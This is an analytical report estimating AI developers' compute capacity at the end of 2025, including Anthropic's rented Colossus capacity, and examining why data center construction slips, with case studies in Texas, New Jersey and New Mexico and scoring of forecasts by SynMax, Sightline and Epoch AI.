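The campuses give a rough minimum for Anthropic's capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with Anthropic as its sole or main user. Anthropic probably also had about 200,000 in Mississippi, and it rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. A total of about one million H100e would fit the spending and the campuses slightly better than Epoch's median does, and it is well within Epoch's interval.

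The prospectus doesn't settle the question. As Tom's Hardware notes, it doesn't give the capacity in gigawatts or the split between types of chip. It describes contracts worth roughly $800 billion, but most of that is for capacity that suppliers haven't delivered yet.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

For Google, Epoch AI has a reasonable estimate of the chips and little evidence on who uses them. It estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 3.4 million were working. Google's finance chief has stated that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. That half includes chips rented to outsiders, such as Anthropic, but also chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The other half serves DeepMind's research and consumer products, along with advertising, maps and much else. Epoch assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud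 half and 57% of the internal half:

3.42 million × (0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57%) = about 1.6 million H100e

The 35% and 57% are educated guesses. Shares of 20% and 40% would give DeepMind about 1.0 million H100e, and shares of 60% and 80% would give it 2.4 million. The one outside estimate, from SemiAnalysis, attributes about 40% of all of Google's compute to DeepMind's training. This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement, because it would leave only 10% for consumer Gemini, advertising, search and everything else outside the cloud business.

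The accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, weakly suggest that DeepMind can use a large share of Google's chips. In 2025, Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research and development, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. DeepMind probably pays much less per chip than OpenAI because it mostly uses Google's own TPUs.

The same problem arises with Meta on a smaller scale. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e of its own chips working at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of that capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division. Much of the rest runs the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. The evidence for an even split is offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast and a similar estimate from SemiAnalysis.

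Meta announced that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business. This may not limit the lab's share much, because capital spending also covers things other than AI. If 60% of capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business, recommendation systems might account for as little as 11% of the total.

Meta also rents chips, but a signed contract doesn't mean the chips are available yet. Its 2025 deal with CoreWeave is worth about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show $2 billion of revenue, with only two customers each contributing more than 10%, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year, several months after signing. That is about a third of the full rate.

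### Colossus 1

In May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 276,000 H100e. Transferring it cuts SpaceXAI's capacity by 43% and raises Anthropic's by 23%, based on figures for the end of 2025. Nobody had to build anything or move any chips, so satellite images and sales records would show no change. An analyst who still assigned the site to the company that built it would overestimate SpaceXAI's capacity and underestimate Anthropic's.

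Google later agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, and the startup Reflection AI took a smaller amount. Epoch estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI before Google's contract began.

Anthropic's contract has since grown. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. The price in Google's contract can be used to estimate how many chips that covers. If Google's GPUs are Blackwells, as Epoch presumes, Google pays about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's original $1.25 billion a month would cover about 380,000 H100e, which fits the description of Colossus 1 plus part of Colossus 2. The new payment would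 cover about 940,000, nearly as many as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025. These estimates are rough because Anthropic may pay a different price.

SpaceX seems to have enough chips for this. In September 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, listed the GPUs at both sites in a post that Heffernan relays in *SpaceX*. They come to about 1.7 million H100e, and the additions he scheduled for October and November would bring the total to 2.8 million. By Epoch's ratios, the chips already installed would need about 1.6 GW of IT power, close to the 1.7 GW that SpaceX reported for September 30.

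These prices also make spending a poorer guide to Anthropic's capacity. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, a dollar rents well under half as much computing as it did at the 2025 prices. An analyst who converted Anthropic's 2026 bill at the old rate would greatly overestimate how many chips it had gained.

The chips could return to SpaceX just as quickly. The agreements extend into 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these terms with those in SpaceX's June prospectus, which would have allowed either side to leave by early November 2026. The earliest exits are now in April and May 2027. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon and Google have no such exit, so a forecast for 2028 can rely on them much more than on Colossus.

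Musk has also claimed that Anthropic will most likely want another 10 GW from SpaceX. Neither company has announced a contract for it, so the 10 GW doesn't belong in an estimate of Anthropic's capacity.

### The five developers' share of the world total

In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, though it called its estimates for the developers more tentative than its usual data. The later figures in the table support the conclusion, adding up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were working. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total is probably between 5 and 7.5 million, or 31% to 47%.

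A longer deployment lag would raise the share. If the lag was two quarters, 12 million H100e were working, and the five developers had about 5.7 million of them, or 47%. Their total is lower than 6.1 million because the longer lag also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were working. Without that adjustment, the share would be overstated at 51%. The adjusted share passes half only if the total also includes Epoch's high estimate for the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models.

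Counting chips by owner would credit DeepMind and Meta's lab with all of their parent companies' working chips. The five developers would then appear to have 55% of the world total, even with the one-quarter lag, and the chips that Anthropic rents from Google would be counted twice.

The five developers' combined capacity grew about fourfold during 2025, while the world's stock tripled, so their share was rising.

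## How a data center gets built, and what delays it

Most of the capacity Anthropic has under contract doesn't exist yet, and other developers have also signed for buildings that are still under construction. How much capacity they can use in 2027 or 2028 depends on when those buildings open. A forecaster who knows the order of the work can often tell from outside whether a promised date is still possible.

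### From land to a paying customer

| Stage | Usual duration | Outside sign that it is complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land | No typical figure, since large companies hold sites in reserve | Deed or long lease, often under an unfamiliar name |
| Power agreement | 7–10 years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas | Signed agreement in utility or regulatory filings |
| Permits | Months to more than a year | Permit in the regulator's records |
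| Long-lead equipment | Over a year for most critical items | Transformers and generators standing on the site |
| Shell | Four months or more for the steel frame alone at Khazna's Ajman site | Finished roof |
| Electrical and cooling installation | About five months from roof to first operation, including the first chips | Cooling units and substation in place |
| Energization | A single date for each building | Grid operator's approval or company statement |
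| Chip installation | Weeks to three months from delivery to first income at CoreWeave | Warm cooling equipment, once the chips run |
| Acceptance | Part of the same period | Landlord's reports of billable capacity |

These durations can't be added to get a total because the stages overlap. A company that can bear the risk orders transformers before it has its permits, and fits out one building while pouring the foundations of the next. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, says the whole process can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) gives two to three years or more for permits, power and construction. Research by Sightline Climate, reported by Latitude Media (2026), finds that a large site typically takes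 more than a year to get power after it has its permits. The three figures are compatible because each is measured from a different stage.

Until construction starts, the evidence that a data center will be built is mostly paperwork, and an announcement is the weakest evidence. Knuhtsen and colleagues start to take a project seriously when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of the following: control of the land, a definite source of power, and permits. They also look for deposits on equipment, which are expensive to abandon.

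Images become more useful once walls go up. For example, the developer Cloudburst planned to have 50 MW running in San Marcos, Texas, by the end of 2026. In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues found that work on the shell hadn't started. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, so the roof had to be finished by early August. Almost nobody builds a data center shell in seven weeks, so the planned date was already unrealistic.

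The last three stages are the hardest to observe and the easiest to confuse with one another. In March 2026 Core Scientific, which builds and leases data centers, had energized 350 MW across its sites but was billing for only about 200 MW, according to Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350 MW Capacity*. Treating energized capacity as capacity in use would have given an estimate about 75% too high.

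### Measured and planned build times

Epoch AI tracks three dates for the largest American sites: when construction starts, when the site first operates, and when facility power reaches 1 GW. Epoch usually gets the first date from images or permits. It often estimates the second using the 150-day assumption, but moves the date later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing after that time.

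Epoch estimated in November 2025 that data centers would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, based on planned timelines. The shortest, 12 months, was a projection for Colossus 2. Quartz (2026) reported in May that the first five sites to reach a gigawatt were expected to do so during 2026. Colossus 2 had probably passed a gigawatt by September 30, 2026, since Colossus 1 accounts for only about 300 MW of the 1.7 GW that SpaceX reported for that date, but it may have taken more than 12 months.

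By September, Oracle had delivered six buildings at Stargate Abilene, with about 880 MW of facility power in total. The seventh would take the site past 1 GW.

Some smaller sites have measured build times. Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, took seven months from the start of construction to its first 8 MW and 20 months to 262 MW. It had a head start because it was a bitcoin mine that already had buildings and a power supply. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius got its first 25 MW about 17 months after land clearing began.

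Based on its own satellite data, SynMax claims that the median build takes five months less than older planning models assume, and that large projects don't take longer than small ones. The figure covers only construction, and a project can spend years waiting for power before construction begins.

### How one delay leads to another

A data center opens when its slowest part is ready, so progress elsewhere may not bring the date forward at all. In 2026 the slowest part is often electrical. The waits below are those that Knuhtsen and colleagues reported in June:

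- Most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive.
- GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main equipment lines for the next three to four years.
- Suppliers quote three to five years for one type of bushing, an insulated connector inside large transformers. A transformer can't ship without it.
- Gas turbines have waits of several years.

Transformer manufacturers need two to three years to expand production. Hitachi Energy, for example, announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect it to start operating until 2028.

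A long wait for a grid connection encourages developers to generate their own electricity, which exposes them to different delays. They need turbines or fuel cells, a gas supply and an air permit. Opponents can challenge the project at a public hearing on the permit, and changing the equipment to satisfy the regulator can restart the technical review. This is roughly what happened to Oracle in New Mexico.

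Chips can also delay construction. Nvidia's GB200 racks need liquid cooling and far more power than earlier server racks, so when Nvidia changes the design, a builder may have to change pipes and wiring. Core Scientific cited GB200 redesigns as one reason for its delays.

Labor shortages make it harder to recover lost time. MEED's article reports that about 41% of American construction workers will retire by 2031 and that nearly one in five electricians is 55 or older. Those figures point to a shortage that develops gradually, so they can't explain why a particular building is late in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Abilene, where they report that companies have been paying inflated wages and housing workers on site.

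Analysts disagree about how much local opposition matters. Olivia Wang of Sightline told Latitude Media that it is "now a true material driver of attrition". Knuhtsen and colleagues counted moratorium bills in at least 12 states by April 2026 but found that the bills barely affected projects due that year. Maine, where less than 5 MW was planned, came closest to a statewide ban.

That argument is weaker now than it was in June. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* links to a report that Loudoun County, Virginia, home to one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications. Any capacity lost to the pause would be some years away, because it affects only projects at the earliest stage, while the Texas measures reached projects that were nearly ready to switch on.

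### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). His office's announcement, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), required the state to finish the audit "before any data center project moves forward". ERCOT responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users. It also stopped approving requests from data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power from the grid.

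ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) lists 17 such sites that the pause could affect by the end of the year. Their combined peak demand is 6,608 MW, but they would reach it over five years, so the amount due in 2026 was much smaller.

On September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centers. The audit asked whether each project would rely on the grid or supply its own electricity (Lahoti and Suazo, 2026, *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero*), which had already made on-site power more attractive. But on-site gas plants need air permits, so for almost eight weeks Texas was blocking both new grid connections and new permits for the main alternative.

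Texas's permit halt ended on November 13, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approving connections, which it had stopped doing almost four months earlier. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* corrects a widely shared story that the state had lifted its whole freeze. ERCOT has to file its findings by December 10, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them on December 17. For a Texas site that was waiting for approval in August, a forecaster should add at least four months to the original date.

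The audit may also make future forecasts easier. By August, ERCOT's queue held requests for more than 474 GW, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects totaling 66.4 GW in its top category and excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 GW from Batch Zero. ERCOT had also reviewed 290 of the technical models that projects must submit and found only about 18% acceptable the first time.

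### Nebius in New Jersey

DataOne, the developer of Nebius' campus in Vineland, New Jersey, had never built an American data center when it set its targets in March 2025. It planned to finish the first 50 MW phase in about four months by using prefabricated parts.

| Capacity | First promised for | Reached | Slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 | 3 months |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4–5 months |
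| 100 MW | End of 2025 | Not by July 12, 2026 | More than 6 months |

Late equipment caused the first delay. The shell went up quickly, but installing the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer. In September 2025 a DataOne executive wrote that delivery of the full 50 MW building was imminent. Satellite images from that month show only enough chillers for 25 MW being installed on the roof. An image from December 15 shows workers still installing the second batch of chillers, when about 25 MW was running instead of the promised 100 MW.

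Nebius gave investors a more optimistic account in November 2025, saying that its contract to supply Microsoft from the site remained on track, according to Converge Digest. That may have been true, because the contract could allow later dates than DataOne's public targets. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat "on track" as confirmation of a particular date.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) uses an image from April 2026 to confirm that the site had cooling for 50 MW. By July there were more chillers on the ground, but they didn't appear to be connected, so Epoch kept its estimate at 50 MW.

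Knuhtsen and colleagues say Vineland's first phase took 10 to 11 months to deliver, even with the delays, and call that very fast by industry standards. But they count from March 2025, and Epoch dates the first land clearing to May 2024. Counting from the land clearing, the first 50 MW took about 20 months.

### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific is converting its Denton bitcoin mine for CoreWeave, which probably rents the chips there to OpenAI. In late 2024, Core Scientific told investors that it would begin delivering capacity to CoreWeave, across all their shared sites, by mid-2025. It technically met that target, since the first 8 MW at Denton started running at the end of May.

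Core Scientific had already disclosed permitting problems when it made the larger promise, 250 MW by the end of 2025. In its filing for the second quarter of 2025, it also reported weather and construction delays. The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that rain and wind stopped crews from pouring concrete, which delayed work by about 60 days, and that completion moved back by several months. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed.

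Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) records 67 MW of capacity at Denton by the end of 2025, 131 MW by early March 2026 and 262 MW by early July. The site had about a quarter of its July capacity at the year-end deadline.

The company's statements match the images. Core Scientific reported in May, on its *CORZ Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), that it had delivered 243 MW of billable capacity to CoreWeave across all its sites. It had promised 250 MW by the end of 2025, so it nearly reached that target four to five months late. According to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, the company still expected to deliver the full contract of 590 MW by early 2027. An eighth building at Denton should add 20 MW by the end of May 2027.

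An experienced builder would have allowed for some bad weather. The redesign for new chips was harder to foresee. Denton is an example of how such problems combine when a schedule has no slack.

### Oracle in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a campus near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, where Oracle will run computing infrastructure for OpenAI. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) describes a site with more than 4,000 workers and nearly finished buildings. The buildings have no electricity, and construction of the power plant hasn't begun.

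The developers originally planned to run the campus on two gas-fired plants, due to start operating in the last quarter of 2026. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and faces a stricter review. The developers asked for limits just under that threshold, at 248.90 and 249.97 tons, but the New Mexico Environment Department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons a year. The developers also hadn't secured the turbines. According to one application, the models would depend on "availability for purchase".

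In April 2026 the developers withdrew the turbine applications and chose fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. Fuel cells generate electricity from gas without burning it and emit far less nitrogen oxide, but the project still needed a new gas pipeline about 18 miles long. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline* reports that federal officials approved 16 miles of the route across public land after a 14-day review. New Mexico's land commissioner twice refused to let the pipeline cross state land.

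The federal energy regulator had meanwhile opened a fuller review of the pipeline, after the developers failed to get a required clearance from the state's historic preservation office. Knuhtsen and colleagues therefore moved their date for first power to 2029 in June. That month, Oracle told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

Events since then have mostly gone against Oracle:

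- In August the pipeline company moved its start date from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).
- In October Oracle redesigned the power plant to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 35%, which meant that the state had to review the new plans.
- In November the developers gave up their right to a permit decision by November 23, as Ashraf, in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*, reports. They and the state then asked to cancel the December hearing.

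The new governor, Deb Haaland, takes office in January and plans to pause large data center development on her first day. The Environment Department told KRWG that it couldn't estimate how long its review would take (*State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026).

Oracle's public statements give little warning of this. In May it told the federal regulator that "time is of the essence" and that delay would jeopardize the project's broader aims. In July, after the second refusal, Oracle said the project remained on schedule (Oladimeji, 2026, *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*).

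Oracle now looks very unlikely to power more than a small part of the campus in the first half of 2027. It would need the permit, the pipeline and a power plant that nobody has started building, all within about seven months. A delay in first power until 2029 is less certain. A dozen states have urged federal regulators to approve the pipeline quickly, and the developers are negotiating for backup power with the local utility, El Paso Electric. If those efforts succeed and the state grants the permit in 2027, some capacity could arrive in 2028.

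Reports usually put the site at 2.5 GW, which is close to the 2,462 MW of fuel cells in the new design, but Bloom says the campus will use only 1,600 MW of this. A forecaster who took the larger figure as facility power would overestimate the campus's power use by more than half, even with the right opening date.

### Ways to build faster

Developers have several ways around these delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe companies that pay for new grid capacity themselves, as Meta did when it agreed with the utility Entergy to fund a dedicated power plant. Others buy land that already has a grid connection. xAI put Colossus 1 in an existing warehouse, and Core Scientific reused its bitcoin mine.

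On-site generation gets the most attention, but only 3% of the data centers due in 2026 planned to rely on it alone, according to Sightline's research. Several of the best-known projects, including Stargate and Meta's Prometheus, combine it with a grid connection. A site with both can open before the utility finishes its work if the gas supply and permits are ready.

Large companies now order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site. Buyers of on-site power equipment commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. Ordering early makes a company's own schedule safer, but while the factories are full, it makes other buyers wait longer. It therefore affects who gets capacity first more than it increases the total. Some American buyers have also turned to Chinese suppliers, which does add equipment to the American market.

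Prefabrication can also increase the total, because factory workers do much of the wiring and pipework that would otherwise need scarce electricians on site. As Vineland shows, prefabrication helps most with the shell, and the builder still has to wait for the slowest supplier.

Some projects do arrive on time. After finding the problems at Denton, SemiAnalysis checked CoreWeave's other sites and concluded that they were on schedule. It predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, and says that CoreWeave later gave matching guidance. That guidance is still only a plan, so CoreWeave's fourth-quarter results will be the first real test of the forecast.

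## Measuring how far timelines slip

Cases like Vineland and Denton show how a site falls behind, but a forecaster who tracks a hundred sites also needs to know how often that happens and by how much. The percentages for 2026 range from about 1% to 50%, mostly because the firms that publish them measure different things.

### What each percentage measures

| Firm | Figure | Share of what | Kind of figure |
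| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sightline Climate | 26% | 110 projects due in 2025 | Measured delay |
| Sightline Climate | 30–50% | 140 projects (16 GW) due worldwide in 2026 | Prediction, February 2026 |
| SynMax | 40% | US AI sites due in 2026 | Risk of running over three months late, spring 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis | about 1% | Its own forecast of what hyperscalers will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 | Revision over six months to June 2026 |
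| SemiAnalysis | under 5% | The same forecast for leased capacity | Revision over six months to June 2026 |

Only Sightline's 26% measures actual delay. It is a share of projects, so a 50 MW building counts as much as a gigawatt campus. The sample may also over-represent ambitious schedules. According to Latitude Media, Sightline's outlook tracks projects larger than 50 MW announced since January 2024. If the 110 projects come from that list, each had at most two years between announcement and due date.

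*Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline expects 30 to 50% of projects due in 2026 to slip to 2027 or later. Sightline's own data could support a higher number. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW of the 16 GW due in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February, and that builds typically take 12 to 18 months. On those figures, almost none of the 11 GW could open by December, and 69% of the capacity would be late. Sightline's forecast may be lower because it counts projects rather than gigawatts, or because it suspects that some of these sites are further along than they appear.

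Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, think Sightline has missed a lot of construction. Sightline found about 5 GW being built, and they say the two largest hyperscalers' own American sites alone exceed that. The comparison may be unfair, because Sightline's 5 GW covers projects due in 2026 and SemiAnalysis doesn't say that its total does. Their stronger objection is that most of the capacity Sightline flags exists only as an announcement, and SemiAnalysis never expected it in 2026.

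SemiAnalysis's own 1% measures how much its forecast changed, not delay, and the forecast had already discounted the dates that its analysts didn't believe. For example, the public schedule had Oracle's New Mexico campus operating in late 2026, so anyone who relied on that schedule would record a long slip. SemiAnalysis had already assumed 2027, so moving the date to 2029 didn't change its forecast for the end of 2026.

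The revisions are also net figures, so sites ahead of schedule can offset delayed ones. The forecast of year-end capacity presumably includes buildings that opened in earlier years. If new buildings made up a quarter of the total (an assumed share), a 1% revision to the total would be a 4% revision to the new capacity. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and nobody can check the accuracy of this one until the year is over.

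SynMax's 40% figure is a judgment about risk. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) relays it from the Financial Times. OpenAI and Oracle disputed the figure and said their Texas sites were on schedule, including one in Shackelford County where early April images showed six of ten plots cleared and work on only one building.

All three firms sell competing data. SynMax gains customers if companies' dates look unreliable, and SemiAnalysis gains customers if rival datasets look unreliable. SemiAnalysis describes the estimates behind the 50% claim as "vibe-coded", meaning that someone had an AI tool assemble them from press releases, but it offers no evidence that Sightline works this way. It also supports its own record by listing delays it called correctly, but a full list of its calls would be more informative.

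The firms agree that newer builders slip most. Established builders also miss deadlines. QTS, which built Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta, has announced nearly 5 GW of projects since January 2024. Sightline found that about a quarter of that capacity was due to open by the end of 2025 but was still under construction. If some of the announced capacity was due later, the slip rate for projects due by the end of 2025 was higher than a quarter.

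### SynMax's test on 168 projects

The most systematic public test is SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* It covers 168 data center projects with 11 GW of capacity. As of September 8, 2025, IIR Energy, a company that tracks industrial projects, expected all of them to be online by June 30, 2026. SynMax made its own forecast of the earliest, median and latest date for each project, based on satellite images and on how long earlier projects took from the same stage. After June, SynMax checked which projects had started up when IIR expected.

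Of the 11 GW on the list, 5.5 GW opened on time. The other half was late, a measured result that matches the top of Sightline's range. SynMax then sorted the projects by comparing IIR's dates with its own forecasts. The table is based on the assumption that a "successfully identified" project is one that missed IIR's date, as SynMax's text implies.

| IIR's date compared with SynMax's forecast | Projects | Capacity | Share of capacity that was late | Average shift |
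| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 99% | 282 days |
| Between the earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% | 106 days |
| Before the median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 69% | 192 days |

The last group should consist of the first two combined, but it has 49 more projects than they do. SynMax gives each group a 90-day margin, which may explain the difference.

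An announced date that already allows for a normal construction time seems to be fairly reliable, although SynMax doesn't mention this. The other 68 projects had 3.5 GW and dates no earlier than SynMax's median. About 5.2 GW of the late capacity was in the group of 100, which leaves only 0.3 GW among the 68, or roughly a tenth of their total.

The 99% is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 12 projects, 11 of which were late. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 62%. Half the capacity was late, so predicting delay for every project would have been right for 50% of capacity. The broader warning, based on SynMax's group of 100, raises that to 69%. SynMax calls this result a coin flip, "as expected", although a coin flip would be right only 50% of the time.

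A larger gap in the test is that SynMax doesn't report how many days its own median forecasts missed by, only how often IIR's dates were wrong. A forecaster can be right that a company's date is too early and still miss the actual date by six months.

SynMax ran the test itself and names no outside reviewer. IIR Energy, which supplied the list of expected dates, is its commercial partner. The start-up dates are usually precise only to the quarter. SynMax forecasts the end of construction and assumes this is close to start-up, but at some sites power has arrived months after the buildings were finished.

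Delays affected the total much less than they affected individual sites. About 10 GW came online in the wider market by June 2026, including 5.3 GW from projects that weren't on the September list. (SynMax's figures are slightly inconsistent, since 5.5 and 5.3 add up to 10.8.) A forecast based on every date on the list would have been 11 GW, only about 10% too high, because unlisted projects nearly made up for the late ones. This also partly explains why SemiAnalysis could see delays everywhere and barely change its forecast. Halving a national forecast because half the listed capacity slips would be a serious mistake, unless the forecaster has another way to count unlisted projects.

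### Scoring Epoch AI's forecasts of November 2025

When Epoch AI launched its site database in November 2025, it published the month it expected each of five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power. Its later pages give IT power, so comparing them with the original forecasts requires a conversion. One gigawatt of facility power corresponds to 833 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 (hyperscalers) and 714 MW at 1.4 (everyone else).

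The outcomes below come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Meta Prometheus*, and from its Abilene entry, updated on November 1, 2026. Slip is measured from the last day of the forecast month, which slightly favors Epoch.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power needed | IT power before and after the crossing | Date of crossing | Slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
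| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 833 MW | 626, then 910 MW | March 23, 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 714 MW | 490, then 946 MW | June 15, 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 833 MW | 636 MW when complete | None planned | Doesn't apply |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 833 MW | 804, then 868 MW | July 2027 (projected) | 13 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 714 MW | 618, then 824 MW | November 1, 2026 (estimated) | 3 months |

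All five forecasts were too early or too high, even though none extended more than nine months ahead. Every site was forecast to pass 1 GW by the end of July, but only two did.

Epoch's forecast for Atlanta was wrong mainly because it overestimated the site's size. In November 2025 Epoch called the site a borderline case. It now estimates that the finished campus will have 636 MW of IT power, which is 763 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 890 MW at 1.4. The last two buildings opened in mid-June, two and a half months after the month when Epoch had expected the site to reach a gigawatt.

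The length of the slip at Prometheus depends on the assumed peak PUE. A value of 1.2 may be too low because the campus mixes Meta's own buildings with weatherproof tents and leased halls. At 1.4, the campus would pass 1 GW in January 2027, about seven and a half months late, compared with thirteen months at 1.2.

New Carlisle's two-month slip is uncertain because capacity arrives in large steps. If Epoch has overestimated the site's IT power by 10%, the March step took it only to 993 MW of facility power. The site would then not reach 1 GW until the next two buildings are added, which Epoch dates to October 19, and the slip would be almost nine months. Colossus 2 has far more margin, since its June step brought it to about 1.3 GW. That estimate draws on chip and power figures from SpaceX's filing.

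Most of these outcomes are the forecaster's own estimates. Epoch dated the March step at New Carlisle from how long earlier buildings had taken, and the last two buildings at Abilene from how far along they looked in March. Oracle's September statement on Abilene is the best outside confirmation of a miss, since the six buildings delivered by then fall short of 1 GW.

One likely reason for the bias is the rule that a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished. The dates on Epoch's own pages suggest a longer wait at these campuses:

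- Building 16 at New Carlisle took about 6 months, and Building 11 about 7.5.
- Building 4 at Abilene took about 8 months.
- Five of the northern tents at Prometheus had roofs by January 18, 2026, and Epoch's October edition projected that they would start operating at the end of November, more than 10 months later.

Roofs are sometimes finished weeks before a satellite image shows them, and the true wait is then even longer. Epoch added four months to the rule for the newest buildings at New Carlisle.

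### How the forecasts have changed since

A forecast edition is a forecast as it stood on a given date. Keeping old editions matters because analysts revise their estimates of past capacity as well as their forecasts. In an edition from around June 2026, Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center on May 28, with 760,000 H100e. The October edition lists 419,000 for the same date, because later evidence indicated that the data center's tents were standing in May but not yet operating. Someone who scored a forecast for Prometheus in June, using the earlier figure, would have judged it nearly right.

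The June edition also allows a second comparison over a shorter period:

| Site | Capacity | Date in the June edition | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e | July 1, 2026 | June 15, 2026 |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 million H100e | June 21, 2026 | October 19, 2026 |
| Prometheus | about 1 million H100e | October 1, 2026 | July 14, 2027 |
| Abilene | 1.0 million H100e | November 1, 2026 | November 1, 2026 |

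Colossus 2 was slightly early, so not all the errors are delays. Abilene's date held only in the sense that Epoch hasn't changed its estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log of changes to the database, lists the last two Abilene buildings under "buildout progress" on November 1. That was the estimated date, so the entry doesn't mean that anyone saw the buildings running.

Projected size can also change more than timing in the log. On October 30 Epoch cut the final capacity it projects for a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e. In June it had expected the first 990,000 H100e there by mid-November. That much capacity would make the campus one of the three largest in the world, but Epoch's latest ranking of the top five doesn't include it.

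Colossus 2 did better against the forecast for its year-end capacity than against the forecast date for reaching one gigawatt. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the latest figure is 1.475 million on 1,246 MW of IT power. The August edition had no such step and went straight from 946 MW to 1,531 MW in February 2027. On November 6, Epoch still listed the site at 946 MW, although SpaceX's total for its Memphis sites implies that Colossus 2 had about 1.4 GW at the end of September. Epoch was probably more than a month behind, so outside estimates can record capacity late as well as early.

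Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026 and the whole campus by September 2027. The first building opened on April 16, about two weeks late. Epoch now expects completion in May 2028, eight months later, mainly because Microsoft redesigned most of the site. Counting those eight months as a construction delay would be misleading, because the original forecast was for a different design.

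The date for the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has stayed at January 2028, but the forecast is untested until that date comes. The planned size is much less settled. Epoch AI projects 1,632 MW of IT power, and according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, Meta now intends to expand the campus to 5 GW.
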